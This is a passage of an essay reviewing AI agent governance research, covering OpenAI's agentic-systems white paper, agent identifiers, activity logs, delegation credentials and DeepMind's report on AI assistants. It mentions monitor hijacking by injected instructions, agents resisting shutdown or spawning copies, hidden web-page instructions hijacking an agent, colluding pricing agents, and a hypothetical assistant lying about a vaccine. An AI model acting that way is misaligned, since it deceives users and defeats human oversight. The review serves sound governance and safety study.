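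Automatic monitoring uses a second AI system to read what the user has no time to read. The deployer or the user can run it, and Shavit called it in many ways the most promising practice. Using the same model as the monitor may at least double computing costs, while a smaller model may miss misbehaviour by a larger one. Deployers who compete on price have a reason to economise on monitoring. A malicious instruction that hijacks the agent can also hijack the monitor when it reads the same text, so the harm goes unreported. When an audience member suggested having a rival company's model check the work, Shavit agreed that more independent reviewers would catch more errors.

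Ethics researchers' main objection to monitoring concerns power. A deployer may have to keep sensitive records of what people ask their agents to do, users may censor themselves, and an authoritarian government could use the system to control people. Shavit and colleagues take this objection seriously and cite surveillance scholars, but they leave open how to balance oversight and privacy.

Attributability means that a victim can trace a harmful agent to the person behind it. Each running agent could carry a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information about its user. Shavit thought this would probably be the deployer's task. Agents could remain anonymous in many situations, but a bank could demand identification before dealing with one. Criminals would have strong reasons to forge the identifiers. Identifiers also would not help people who never deal with the agent,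 such as victims of a hacker who uses one to break into their computers. The white paper only sketches the idea, which researchers worked out alongside activity logs in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) and later designs.

Interruptibility is the ability to turn an agent off. Deployers should ensure that a user can always stop an agent or withdraw a particular power, such as access to a bank account. Stopping cleanly is the difficult part. If an agent has invited two of the five people for a meeting when its user shuts it down, someone has to tell those two that the meeting may not happen. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the agent should prepare such a message before it starts, but for complicated tasks the clean-up might itself require an agent. The shutdown also has to stop any other agents that the first one has started.

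If the user cannot or will not act, the deployer or the data centre could stop the agent, but they would need to know roughly what they were running, which again puts privacy at risk. Safety researchers have long worried about an agent that resists shutdown or starts copies of itself. Shavit told his audience that this was a great thought experiment but also an engineering problem, and that it was odd nobody was working on it.

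Shavit and colleagues do not claim that the seven practices are enough. None of them protects an agent from hijacking, and even together they would not fully deal with the risks of systems in use in 2023, let alone catastrophic risks from more advanced ones.

### Harms that no single agent causes

The white paper also covers four indirect impacts of many people using many agents. Its references show roughly where each concern came from.

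The idea of adoption races came mainly from research on safety and international security, including Dan Hendrycks's work on catastrophic risk and studies of military competition. A software company that suspects its rival of using unsupervised coding agents may feel forced to do the same, even if the agents occasionally write serious security flaws. Every company then has vulnerable code, although each would have preferred to adopt the agents more slowly.

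Ethics researchers have long worried about job displacement, but the white paper approaches it through economics. Shavit and colleagues expect agents to make more tasks automatable, which could raise productivity but also leave many workers without jobs or with less secure ones. They cite an estimate of labour-market effects by a group including Tyna Eloundou and Pamela Mishkin, who also co-wrote the white paper. They add that people without digital skills, access or a say in design may lose out, which is closer to how ethics researchers describe the problem.

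The idea of a balance between offence and defence comes from security research. Human defenders can keep up with cyberattacks partly because human attackers can launch only a limited number. If agents automate attacks more easily than defence, computer systems become less secure, though the reverse could also happen. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" suggests investing early in technologies that favour defenders, citing Jonas Sandbrink, Allan Dafoe and colleagues.

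Shavit and colleagues combine ethics and safety research in their discussion of correlated failures. Fairness researchers had studied "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on similar systems and the same person may be turned away everywhere. Research on attacks against language models had found that a prompt which corrupts one model often corrupts others with similar training. In the paper's example, a lender's chatbot normally fails on 1 per cent of applications, and a few employees handle those cases. If every copy fails at once, lending stops. Employees who might have warned about this would have struggled to justify the cost of extra staff for something that had never happened.

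In his talk, Shavit mentioned the "big divide" over immediate and long-term harms and said agents raised concerns about both. He described a continuum from ordinary malfunctions to a gradual catastrophe in which people hand more and more control to unreliable systems. Chan and colleagues had made much the same argument about collective self-government. But the white paper does not discuss the dispute or say which concerns should come first, so, except in its treatment of correlated failures, it is closer to compartmentalized coexistence than to critical bridging.

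### Authors and reviewers

Shavit described the white paper as a joint effort by OpenAI's policy research team. According to OpenAI's announcement of *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, his Harvard doctorate was about ways to enforce international treaties on large-scale AI training. He had also led AI policy at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, and specialised in the safety and security of the most advanced AI systems.

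Shavit's co-authors had worked on a wider range of subjects. Miles Brundage had written about cooperation between AI developers with Amanda Askell and Gillian Hadfield, and Cullen O'Keefe had worked with Shavit and many others on regulating frontier AI to protect public safety. Eloundou and Mishkin had studied jobs. David G. Robinson had written a book about how patients, surgeons and officials shaped the American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys, a typical subject for ethics research. Shavit, the first-named of the three lead authors, was clearly a safety researcher, but not all of the sixteen authors were.

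The 24 people thanked for their comments include prominent figures from both communities. Hendrycks had written about AI catastrophe, and Laura Weidinger had led a taxonomy of language model risks for FAccT in 2022. Seth Lazar had also commented on Chan and colleagues' paper. Rebecca Crootof had written about the law of keeping humans in the loop, and Hadfield had proposed a national registry for large AI models. An acknowledgement does not show whether the authors took the advice, and it is much weaker evidence of collaboration than writing a paper together.

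### The grants and the agenda

Alongside the white paper, OpenAI offered outside researchers grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for projects lasting three to eight months (*Research into Agentic AI Systems*, 2023). Applications opened on 14 December 2023 and closed on 20 January 2024. Anyone could apply, though OpenAI particularly welcomed academics, non-profits and independent researchers, and it excluded commercial products. OpenAI mentioned bias and unequal access in the call, as well as the loss of human control, so both ethics and safety researchers had reason to apply.

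These grants were small by OpenAI's standards. UMBC's funding notice *OpenAI research grants* lists them alongside the company's Superalignment Fast Grants, for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Those ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, while the largest grant for work on agents was $100,000.

In April 2024 Shavit said that his colleague Rosie had led the programme, that it had allocated many large grants, and that he looked forward to the results. Neither his remarks nor the call included the name of a recipient or a resulting publication. Without those names, the programme is evidence that OpenAI paid for outside work, but not that it brought the two communities together.

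OpenAI, which sells agents, arguably set the agenda for research on governing them. The topics in its call match the white paper's seven practices almost one for one. A year later, the AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) offered up to $500,000 per project and listed the white paper as relevant literature on agent identity. OpenAI had helped pay for that fund too, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and philanthropic partners, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

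In OpenAI's defence, it asked for help and said it did not have the answers. Shavit and colleagues attach 35 open questions to the seven practices, write that developers neither can nor should settle them alone, and say they hope not to bias the discussion. The AI Safety Fund says that it is independent of its funders and that criticising them does not disqualify an applicant. Other researchers were also free to ignore OpenAI's terminology, and some did. *The AI Agent Index* followed Chan and colleagues instead, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites OpenAI's definition as one of several alternatives to its own.

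The reply rebuts the charge that OpenAI dictated the answers, but choosing the questions is also a form of influence. Chan and colleagues had considered barring highly agentic systems from sectors such as finance and health care. The 35 questions are about how to test, supervise, trace and stop agents that somebody has already decided to deploy, and none is about whether to impose such a bar. The grant call also favored work that could influence the development of agents within about a year.

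## 2024 to early 2025: identifiers, logs and agent infrastructure

OpenAI's white paper only sketched how victims might trace a harmful agent to the person behind it. Alan Chan, the lead author of the 2023 FAccT paper on agency, developed a fuller design with eleven co-authors in *Visibility into AI Agents*, which appeared at FAccT in June 2024. The paper defines visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. People already want such information when they delegate work to others, which is why employers hold performance reviews, shareholders rely on financial audits and citizens can request government records.

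Testing an agent before release can't show how it will behave in use, because users may later retrain the model, connect it to outside tools, or add scaffolding (software that keeps calling the model so that it works towards a goal). Two agents built on the same model can also behave differently if their users give them different instructions.

The twelve authors came mainly from governance, law and safety, although FAccT is an ethics conference. Four were at GovAI, and others were at Cambridge, Harvard Law School and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Three had also co-written the 2023 paper, including David Krueger, whose stated goal is existential safety. Lennart Heim had co-written a proposal that companies supplying computing power verify their customers' identities. Shalaleh Rismani, the 2023 co-author with the clearest record in ethics, appears this time only in the acknowledgements, as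 does OpenAI's Yonadav Shavit.

### Five risks

*Visibility into AI Agents* concentrates on risks that grow when no human takes part in each step. Each of them calls for different information.

| Risk | How it arises | What somebody needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | An agent completes a whole harmful project, so its user needs less skill and time | How people use agents, and who used this one |
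| Overreliance and disempowerment | People and institutions depend on agents for important work, and cannot easily spot a fault or stop | How far they depend on agents, and whether the agents are good enough |
| Delayed and diffuse impacts | Harm builds up slowly over many cases that each look normal | What agents do over long periods and in many sectors |
| Multi-agent risks | Agents set one another off, as trading algorithms did in the 2010 flash crash, or share a weakness because they share a model | How groups of agents interact |
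| Sub-agents | An agent starts other agents, any of which can malfunction or fall to an attack | Which agents it started, and what they are doing |

Delayed and diffuse impacts are the closest to FAccT's usual subjects. In the paper's example, a company tells an agent to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most in the long run. The agent screens CVs, interviews candidates, makes the final choice and then analyses how the new employees perform. If it is biased against some group, each rejection may look normal on its own, and the worst effects may become apparent only when somebody compares many companies.

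Sub-agents matter more to safety researchers because they complicate the shutdown problem that OpenAI described. The paper notes that there was no method for telling when one agent had created another. For fuller lists of risks, it refers readers to Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's taxonomy of societal-scale risks and to the taxonomy of harms that Renee Shelby and Rismani published at AIES.

### Identifiers and agent cards

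An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's outputs or requests that shows that an agent is involved, or which agent it is. Watermarks already do this for some AI-generated text, pictures and sound. An identifier would also cover actions, such as a booking or a bank transfer.

Designers have to choose which outputs carry the identifier. It can be a watermark in a picture, though a determined user may be able to remove it, or a line of text in the header of a request to an airline's booking software. It may be enough to mark only purchases, or requests for computing power above a certain amount.

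They also have to choose who can see it. For a payment, that could be the bank, the other party, the company that runs the bank's software interface, or all of them. Other agents may need to see it too, since some risks come from agents dealing with one another.

Finally, they have to decide how specific the identifier should be. A hotel clerk who wants to know whether an email came from software only needs an identifier that shows an agent was involved, but an investigator needs to know which agent it was. A unique identifier may also need cryptography to prove that it belongs to the agent presenting it.

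An agent card attached to the identifier can hold more information. The card can describe the underlying system, including its test results, past incidents and the components it depends on. It can describe the particular agent, including its goal, tools and permissions, how long it will run, and whether a person or another agent started it. It can also name the people and companies involved, from the user to the supplier of computing power.

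The agent card follows the tradition of the model cards and datasheets that ethics researchers had developed. Unlike a model card, which describes a product that thousands of people may use, an agent card may include what one person asked an agent to do. This detail makes it more useful to an investigator and much more sensitive.

### Monitoring without a record, and logs that last

Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen, so that the deployer, or a service the agent is using, can step in. A simple check needs only the current action and a rule to compare it with, so no record has to be stored. *Visibility into AI Agents* compares this to a messaging app's filter, which can delete a harmful message instantly without anyone archiving the chats. Avoiding stored records matters to businesses with trade secrets. Some cloud companies already offered customers a service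 that checked for abuse without logging, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

Monitoring works best for enforcing clear rules, such as a ban on an activity, a limit on the tools an agent may use, or a usage cap. A deployer could also pause an unusually large payment until the user confirms it, much as banks do when they suspect fraud.

Some problems can be detected only by monitoring several agents together. If pricing agents at rival companies raise their prices together, they may be colluding even though each one's behaviour looks innocent. Identifiers would help the monitor establish which agents had dealt with one another. But a monitor can detect that prices are moving together only if it stores earlier prices, so the advantage of keeping no record is weaker here. A monitor that keeps no record would also miss a biased hiring agent, since no single rejection breaks a rule.

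An activity log records an agent's inputs and outputs for later study. The least detailed logs would contain only summaries, samples or actions above a certain level of significance. At the other extreme, a regulator might require a deployer to record everything an agent does in a high-risk setting. Separate logs could cover the tools an agent used, its written reasoning and its memory. The deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool changed the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's log is better for understanding the effects of the tool itself. More detailed logs help investigators but cost more to collect and analyse and expose more about the user.

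The paper explains why a log may have to be kept long after the agent has stopped, though it does not set a retention period. Harm may appear later. The user may also start a new agent with the old one's instructions and memory, in which case an investigator would have to combine the two logs. Long retention conflicts with the ability to delete logs after a certain time, which deployers were promising their business customers.

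### Tracing a scam

*Visibility into AI Agents* briefly describes how a regulator might deal with a scam, and the case shows why the measures work better together. Suppose a man pays for an investment that doesn't exist, and the seller turns out to be an agent. He complains to a financial regulator, which finds an agent identifier on the transaction. The identifier leads to an agent card, which shows which company deployed the agent and whether a person or another agent started it. The regulator asks the company to investigate and, if necessary, shut the agent down.

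The company then checks the log. If the user told the agent to invent the investment, the user is a fraudster. If the agent began asking strangers for money only after reading a web page with hidden instructions, somebody hijacked it, and the user may be another victim. The identifier and the card lead the regulator to the right company, but the log is needed to tell which of these happened, so the company must still have it when the complaint arrives.

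Chan, Kolt and colleagues considered a harder case in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), which shares seven of its ten authors with the FAccT paper. In their scenario, a scammer's agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps with different deployers, and each one makes phone calls. Each sub-agent gives the telephone company an ID that links to its parent agent, and the company keeps the ID with the call record. When victims complain, the police take the IDs from the call records, obtain a warrant for the deployers' logs if necessary, and follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

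Chan and Kolt's group acknowledges that the IDs might only save time, because the police could instead ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' IP addresses. The scammer could also choose deployers that do not issue IDs, or run the agents without a deployer. The telephone company could refuse to connect agents without IDs, but it would first have to recognise that the caller was an agent.

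### Making an ID hard to forge

*IDs for AI Systems* assigns each ID to an instance, meaning one user and one history of interaction, roughly a single chat session. It compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the maintenance history of one particular Boeing 747. Ordinary user accounts are less precise because one user may run several agents, and the access codes that software uses to log in to a service usually don't identify that software elsewhere. A basic ID could be a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. It would link to the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or were created by it.

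An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one in a respectable deployer's name, or copy a genuine ID onto a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. To prevent copying, a deployer has to bind the ID to the particular output it accompanies, as the C2PA standard does for claims about the origin of a piece of content.

All this establishes who issued the ID, but not whether its information is correct. Documentation can fall out of date; as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card. An attacker could also send spam under someone else's badly protected ID, which might get an innocent person accused. Chan and Kolt's group therefore advises against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

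### The privacy objection

If agents shop, write and negotiate for people, records of what agents do largely show what their users do. These records may also be easier to collect, because so much of the activity passes through a few deployers. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that governments or deployers could use such records for unjustified surveillance. Even an ID without a name may identify its user through the times and details of the agent's actions. Advertisers could follow the same ID from site to site, as they do with cookies, and learn what its user likes. Chan and colleagues add that political actors could then try to influence people's votes through the assistants they rely on.

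The main safeguard in the FAccT paper is to collect information in proportion to the risk, so that an agent trading shares leaves a fuller record than one choosing a film. It also proposes limiting access in two ways. The first limits the detail a reader can see, which might be only aggregate statistics, individual records without users' names, or full records. The second limits the number of records, so that a reader might get all of them, only those that match an approved search, or a few in response to a justified request. A researcher studying how many hospitals rely on agents could use aggregate statistics, perhaps protected by differential privacy, a technique that limits what the figures reveal about any one person. In the scam case, the regulator needs one agent's full log, and could be required to show a compelling need and get approval from an independent adjudicator.

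Another option is a data trust, an idea the paper takes from Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence. Users, or representatives who answer to them, would decide what others may do with the data. This is the only one of these safeguards that gives users a say, and it would take some control away from both deployers and governments.

These measures do more to stop unauthorized people from reading a log than to address the objection that the log should not exist. Hackers can steal a database despite its access rules, and a government can order a deployer to hand it over. The strongest protection is therefore to collect less data, which conflicts with keeping long, detailed logs.

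Chan and his co-authors raised these objections to their own proposals, and an opponent might well have pressed them harder. They drew partly on critics who had studied earlier technologies. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites research on online anonymity by Jonathan Zittrain and others for the warning that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, suppress new ideas and expose people to harassment. *IDs for AI Systems* cites Maarten Sap and colleagues' finding that toxic-language detectors can be biased against African American English. Ranking users by how risky their agents seemed could unfairly exclude people in a similar way.

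The designs do least to address the powerlessness of people whom agents harm. *Visibility into AI Agents* concedes, citing Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's 2018 article on the limits of transparency, that these people may understand exactly what happened and still be unable to do anything about it. Under the scheme, deployers and service providers hold the logs, and regulators can ask for them. A traveller disputing a charge would have to persuade one of these parties to check the logs.

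### Agents without a deployer

The scheme mostly assumes that a company runs the agent and can therefore attach identifiers and keep logs. But people can download a model and run an agent on their own or rented hardware. They can also combine systems from several deployers, which means no single deployer sees the whole agent, and a criminal might do this deliberately.

*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests two other points of control. Companies that rent out computing power could look for customers running very large numbers of agents and ask them for proof of identifiers or logs. Banks, shops and other online services could refuse requests from agents without an identifier. An agent could try to get round this by using the website as a person would, so services might need tests that tell humans from software, or proof of identity for high-risk actions.

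Both options would concentrate power. A few companies dominate the market for rented computing power, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. If services accept only agents from approved deployers, users may have to accept excessive logging or an agent that works badly in their language. *IDs for AI Systems* also raises the possibility that agents with IDs will deal mainly with one another. Anyone who objected to the IDs would then have to give up a large part of online life to avoid them.

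The FAccT paper's preferred remedy is to start with voluntary standards and free, open-source tools for adding identifiers. Its model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free certificates that websites need for secure connections. With a similar service, people could run their own agents and still pass a bank's check. Identifiers could be compulsory only for dangerous services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, or for larger businesses. Users who adopted the measures might also face less legal liability.

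This is a sensible way to protect ordinary users, but, as the paper acknowledges, criminals have no reason to follow a voluntary standard. Unless people are compelled to use it, the scheme will be better at tracing accidents and careless users than at catching the criminals in the scam case.

### From identifiers to agent infrastructure

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* included identifiers in a larger plan for agent infrastructure, meaning shared technical systems outside the agent that attribute, shape or remedy what agents do. The paper compares this infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and emergency lanes, which make roads safer however well drivers are trained.

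| Function | Systems | What they could do for a travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding, certification, agent IDs | Show the airline that a real person is behind the agent |
| Interaction | Separate channels for agents, oversight layers, communication protocols, commitment devices | Let the user reject a booking, or let two agents make a binding deal |
| Response | Incident reporting, rollbacks | Report a faulty agent and cancel what it bought |

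Identity binding means verifying who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it only when required, for example in a court case. The airline would then know that somebody was answerable without knowing who. This answers the privacy objection better than putting the user's details on a card, although much depends on who the intermediary is.

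*Infrastructure for AI Agents* discusses a discouraging precedent for agent certification, the company TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. If agent certificates are equally easy to get, the least reliable companies will have the most reason to want them.

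Bad infrastructure can also be hard to replace. The protocol that directs traffic between internet networks does not verify the routes they announce, and in 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide. Years later, networks were still slow to adopt a more secure version. A company might also design an ID system to reject its competitors' IDs.

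This paper had a more mixed group of authors. Chan was still the lead author, but the three senior authors were Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Seth Lazar and Gillian Hadfield, who had both commented on OpenAI's white paper. Some of the paper's concerns are about commercial power. For example, it warns that companies that depend on advertising might prefer protocols that make it hard for agents to block ads. But it sets aside diffuse effects such as widespread unemployment to keep its scope manageable, so it omits part of what the 2024 paper had listed as a risk.

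### Credentials that limit what an agent may do

An identifier does not show whether the user authorised the agent's actions. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, set out to prove that authorisation as well as the agent's identity. Five of the eight authors, including lead author Tobin South, were at MIT, and one of those five was also at Harvard Law School. Chan was also a co-author. They focus mainly on the concerns of security engineers and lawyers, such as who authorised an action and whether anyone can check it.

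They start from two protocols that already run much of the web. OAuth 2.0 lets people give one service limited access to another, for instance so that an online calendar can read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is, through a provider such as Google. In their design, the user logs in to the provider, registers the agent there and then signs a credential for it. A service that deals with the agent can check three linked tokens, which are small digital documents:

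- The user's ID token confirms who the user is, as in an everyday login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and when its permission expires. It can also tell the service where to check for a cancelled permission or send a record of what the agent did.

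If the shopping agent in OpenAI's cheesecake example had carried a token limiting it to two grocery sites and a small budget, an airline that checked the token would have refused to sell it the ticket to Japan, even if the agent had badly misread the request. But a similar token would not stop an AI travel agent with permission to buy flights from booking one to the wrong Portland.

The limits have to be precise enough for ordinary software to enforce. South and colleagues suggest that users describe them in plain language and have a language model translate them into formal rules. In their example, a user allows an agent into the folders for one project but not the financial ones. The model produces a list of folders, which the user checks before the rule takes effect. South and colleagues prefer to limit the resources an agent can reach rather than the tasks it can perform, because tasks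 are hard to define and a hijacked agent still can't open a folder that the system has locked. The translation is the weak point, because the model may get it wrong, an attacker may trick it into writing a broader rule, and users who see too many approval requests stop reading them.

The choice of protocol also affects privacy. South and colleagues warn that an OpenID provider such as Google handles every login, so it could follow a person's agents from service to service and build a detailed profile. They discuss an alternative, the World Wide Web Consortium's Verifiable Credentials, which let an agent disclose only the facts a service needs and do not depend on one central provider. However, OpenID is easier to adopt, and companies have much more experience of running it on a large scale. South and colleagues expect a mixture of the two to be the most practical.

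### Who would adopt it

Services have the clearest reason to ask for credentials because they suffer much of the harm from spam, fraud and malfunctioning agents. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends that they experiment with admitting agents without IDs but limiting how many requests those agents can make. Governments could require IDs for large financial transactions. Users would then want credentials so that services accept their agents, and deployers would supply them to keep those users. Secure web connections spread in a similar way, without central enforcement, after browsers began warning people about sites that lacked them.

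*Infrastructure for AI Agents* expects online platforms to be crucial. Customers who hire a freelancer's agent may want to know that a person is responsible for the work, and platforms want to keep out people who control hundreds of fake accounts. One man allegedly defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and using fake accounts to stream it. The incentives are weaker for tools that cost a business money. A shop may resist rollbacks because it cannot plan its stock if agents keep cancelling orders. Users who can undo everything may also supervise their agents less carefully.

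IDs also have little value until many others recognise them. An oversight layer, which lets a user review and reject an agent's actions, is useful even if nobody else has one. A company with a limited budget therefore has a reason to build the oversight layer first and leave the shared ID system to others.

### Identity protocols in 2026

In 2026, agents still largely depend on protocols designed for people. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 review of standards, names the dominant ones as OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and SAML, an older standard for logging in to several services at once. Without modification, these protocols leave anyone who runs an agent with two bad options. The agent can reuse its user's token, which means the service can't tell them apart, or it can use a permanent access key that opens far more than the task requires. Either way, it becomes harder to establish who did what.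 One partial remedy is to keep the real passwords and keys in a digital vault and give the agent only a reference to them.

There are many proposals for improvement. Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposed an extension that would let services verify both an agent and the chain of people and agents that authorised it. This is one author's proposal, although its full title presents it as a standard extension. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) cites the papers on IDs and authenticated delegation, as well as draft rules from the Internet Engineering Task Force for agents acting on a user's behalf.

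The biggest gap concerns agents that pass work to other agents. *AI Identity* reports that if a user authorises one agent, which delegates to a second, which delegates to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service involved trace the permission back to the user. The task force's draft on this is at an early stage. The scammer with several sub-agents would still be hard to trace, because the standards don't link their IDs.

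## April 2024: a joint report on AI assistants

Google DeepMind published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) on 19 April 2024. Its twenty chapters address how an agent ought to treat the people it deals with, which identifiers and logs do not settle, even when they show which agent did something and for whom. Companies were building advanced AI assistants at the time but had generally not deployed them, according to Axios' *Google finds AI agents pose fresh ethical challenges* (2024).

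Gabriel and colleagues define an AI assistant as an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language and whose function is to plan and carry out actions for a user, in line with that user's expectations. Because the definition refers to a function, an assistant that sends an email its user did not expect is still an assistant, though a malfunctioning one. To meet expectations, an assistant should follow instructions, avoid surprising its user, and check before it does anything the user may not expect. OpenAI's hypothetical shopping assistant, which bought a plane ticket to Japan, would have surprised its user and failed to check first.

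### Four parties instead of two

In their chapter on alignment, Gabriel and Keeling describe a relation among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society, which includes people who do not use the assistant. Discussions of alignment usually consider only an AI system and the person or group whose wishes it should serve. Gabriel and Keeling consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, or if it harms the user or society without benefiting anybody.

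| Who gains | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | The assistant manipulates its user to serve its own goals |
| Assistant | Society | The assistant manipulates its user in a way that spreads misinformation |
| User | Society | The user dominates other people or passes costs on to them |
| Developer | User | The company manipulates the user to serve its own goals |
| Developer | Society | The company benefits from a product that creates undue risk or undermines valuable institutions |
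| Society | User | The assistant restricts the user too much for the sake of national security |
| Nobody | User | The assistant breaks and harms the user |
| Nobody | Society | The assistant is unfair in a way that helps no one |

Gabriel and Keeling deliberately leave some pairings out. Strong privacy protections may deprive a developer of valuable data, but Gabriel and Keeling see this as a commercial problem and not necessarily a moral one. They also assume that assistants of this kind have no moral standing, so a user does not wrong the assistant by ignoring its goals.

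Including the developer makes a company's commercial motives part of the alignment problem. Ethics researchers had been writing about those motives for years, while much safety research concerned systems that fail to do what their designers want. Gabriel and Keeling would call an assistant misaligned if it kept lonely people talking because its maker profits from their attention, even though it does what its designers want.

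### Five seats for one traveller

Suppose a storm cancels a flight, and a traveller's AI assistant immediately reserves refundable seats on five later ones. The traveller takes the first flight that leaves, and the assistant cancels the other four bookings. He is delighted, and the developer has a loyal customer. But the passengers queuing at the airline's desk, who have no assistant, are told that every flight is full and spend the night at the airport.

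This assistant could pass one of the most influential tests of the time, proposed by Amanda Askell and colleagues in 2021, which requires an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. It helped its user and told no lies. In the short version of the test, harmlessness mainly means not causing offence or giving dangerous assistance, and reserving a seat does neither. On the four-party account, however, the assistant favoured its user at society's expense.

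Askell and colleagues also proposed a deeper standard, under which an aligned system serves the interests of a group of people, so the stranded passengers' interests could count too. Gabriel and Keeling object that people presumably want their own assistant to take their side to some extent, so strict impartiality may be the wrong standard. They add that some claims are rights, which nobody should simply weigh against other people's interests. It would be wrong for the assistant to get its user a seat by revealing another passenger's medical history, however badly the user needed to travel.

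Neither point settles how many seats the assistant may hold. Holding one spare seat seems prudent and holding five seems greedy, and Gabriel and Keeling expect intuition to be enough in many cases. For other cases, they appeal to principles that people would endorse after a fair process, such as public deliberation or consultation with representative samples of society and the communities most affected. This is a reasonable answer to who should decide, but an engineer still needs a number, and the word "disproportionately" doesn't give one.

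The problem gets worse when everyone has an assistant. Each assistant has a reason to hold extra seats because the others are doing it, and planes take off with empty seats while people wait in the terminal. Gabriel and colleagues discuss such collective action problems in a chapter on cooperation, where assistants that each serve their own user well can produce a bad result for users as a group. The airline could limit the number of seats held under each agent identifier if agents had identifiers.

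### How the chapters divide the subject

The safety chapter deals mainly with accidents, including cases where a system remains competent but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers gave the language model Gopher ten examples of sums in which it first had to ask for the values of two unknowns. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied, "What's 6?" The chapter also describes a hypothetical scheduling assistant that learns that its user likes to meet people in restaurants. When a pandemic begins, the user would rather avoid them, but the assistant lies about how well a vaccine works so that it can keep booking tables.

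The chapter on misuse covers hacking, fraud and state surveillance. It also covers the trust people place in whoever controls an assistant when they let it guide their decisions. A malicious controller could nudge many of them at once. This danger is harder to spot, and Rodriguez and his co-authors point out that it might not break any law or terms of service. The related chapter on influence distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation.

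Other chapters cover subjects more central to AI ethics. Human-like features in an assistant can undermine its user's privacy and autonomy, and users may come to depend on it emotionally. The privacy chapter covers, among other questions, what an assistant may disclose about people when it communicates with another assistant. That question becomes more pressing if millions of assistants interact on people's behalf, a future that Gabriel and Manzini (2024) asked readers to imagine in *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*.

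In the chapter on access, Gabriel and colleagues consider who might be left without an assistant, or with one that works badly for them, and how this could deepen inequality. The chapter on economic effects covers employment, job quality, productivity and inequality, with teaching and programming assistants as case studies. Other chapters cover well-being, trust, misinformation, the environment and evaluation.

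### Who wrote with whom

Of the report's 57 authors, 52 listed an affiliation with Google, counting its Jigsaw unit. The other five were at University College London, Delft, Edinburgh and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or worked independently. The authors include Laura Weidinger and Renee Shelby, who wrote taxonomies of risks and harms for ethics conferences, and Victoria Krakovna, whose safety research includes work on systems that exploit loopholes in their instructions.

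Each chapter lists its own authors, which is better evidence of who worked together than the shared title page. Of the first nine chapters, which include alignment, safety, misuse and influence, only the safety chapter brings together people with clear records in ethics and people with clear records in safety. Krakovna wrote it with Zachary Kenton, Verena Rieser, Geoff Keeling and Iason Gabriel. Kenton had published on the alignment of language models and on how to identify an AI system's goals, Gabriel on justice and fairness in AI, and Keeling on manipulation. Neither Krakovna nor Kenton helped write any of the other eight chapters.

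The number of joint chapters depends on how Gabriel is classified. He had also written about value alignment, which some people treat as part of safety. If he counts as a member of both communities, eight of the nine chapters are joint work, but only because he is an author of all eight. Keeling is an author of the same eight, and Arianna Manzini of five. These three ethicists worked across several chapters, while most of the specialists wrote only about their own subjects.

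### What to do about assistants in use

The misuse chapter contains the most detailed advice on deployed assistants in the first half of the report. Rodriguez and his co-authors warn developers not to rely too heavily on pre-release precautions, because many risks come from the way people connect an assistant to other software. They want developers to keep checking assistants in use and to measure the effects of successful misuse across the population. They also want developers to be able to disable an assistant's actions or connections quickly when someone finds an unforeseen way to abuse it.

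The report also advises developers to consider giving independent security researchers access to their models, and governments to help build up third-party "red teams", which attack a system to find its weaknesses. Rodriguez and his co-authors would also like companies to disclose what they find to other developers or regulators. They suggest a possible model in an American process for software flaws, which they say encourages companies to report by removing the risk of liability. That might well produce more reports, but it could also leave somebody harmed by a flaw with nobody to sue.

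The report's advice elsewhere is more general. The well-being chapter recommends that experts in health and psychology choose how to measure an assistant's effects on its users after release. In the trust chapter, Gabriel and colleagues argue that well-founded trust depends on third-party governance as well as on the assistant's design and the company's own practices. The Decoder, a technology news site, also highlighted the report's calls for controls on misinformation, better access and research on economic effects.

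Enforcement gets much less attention. One group of measures in the misuse chapter has "enforcement" in its heading, but these consist of cooperation, encouragement, incentives and joint crisis exercises. Rodriguez and his co-authors propose no penalty for a developer that ignores the advice, and they do not say who could order it to withdraw an assistant.

The gap matters most for the two rows of the table in which the developer gains. A company has strong reason to stop its assistant from deceiving users for the assistant's own ends, but less reason to stop manipulation that makes the company money. Gabriel and Keeling write that the principles used to train models are often not transparent and draw on developers' private decisions, and they expect the public to keep asking, "Who gave you the right to decide?" They think governments are best placed to make the laws, but until governments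 do so, the developer decides whether it has favoured itself.

### Integration, or a division of labour?

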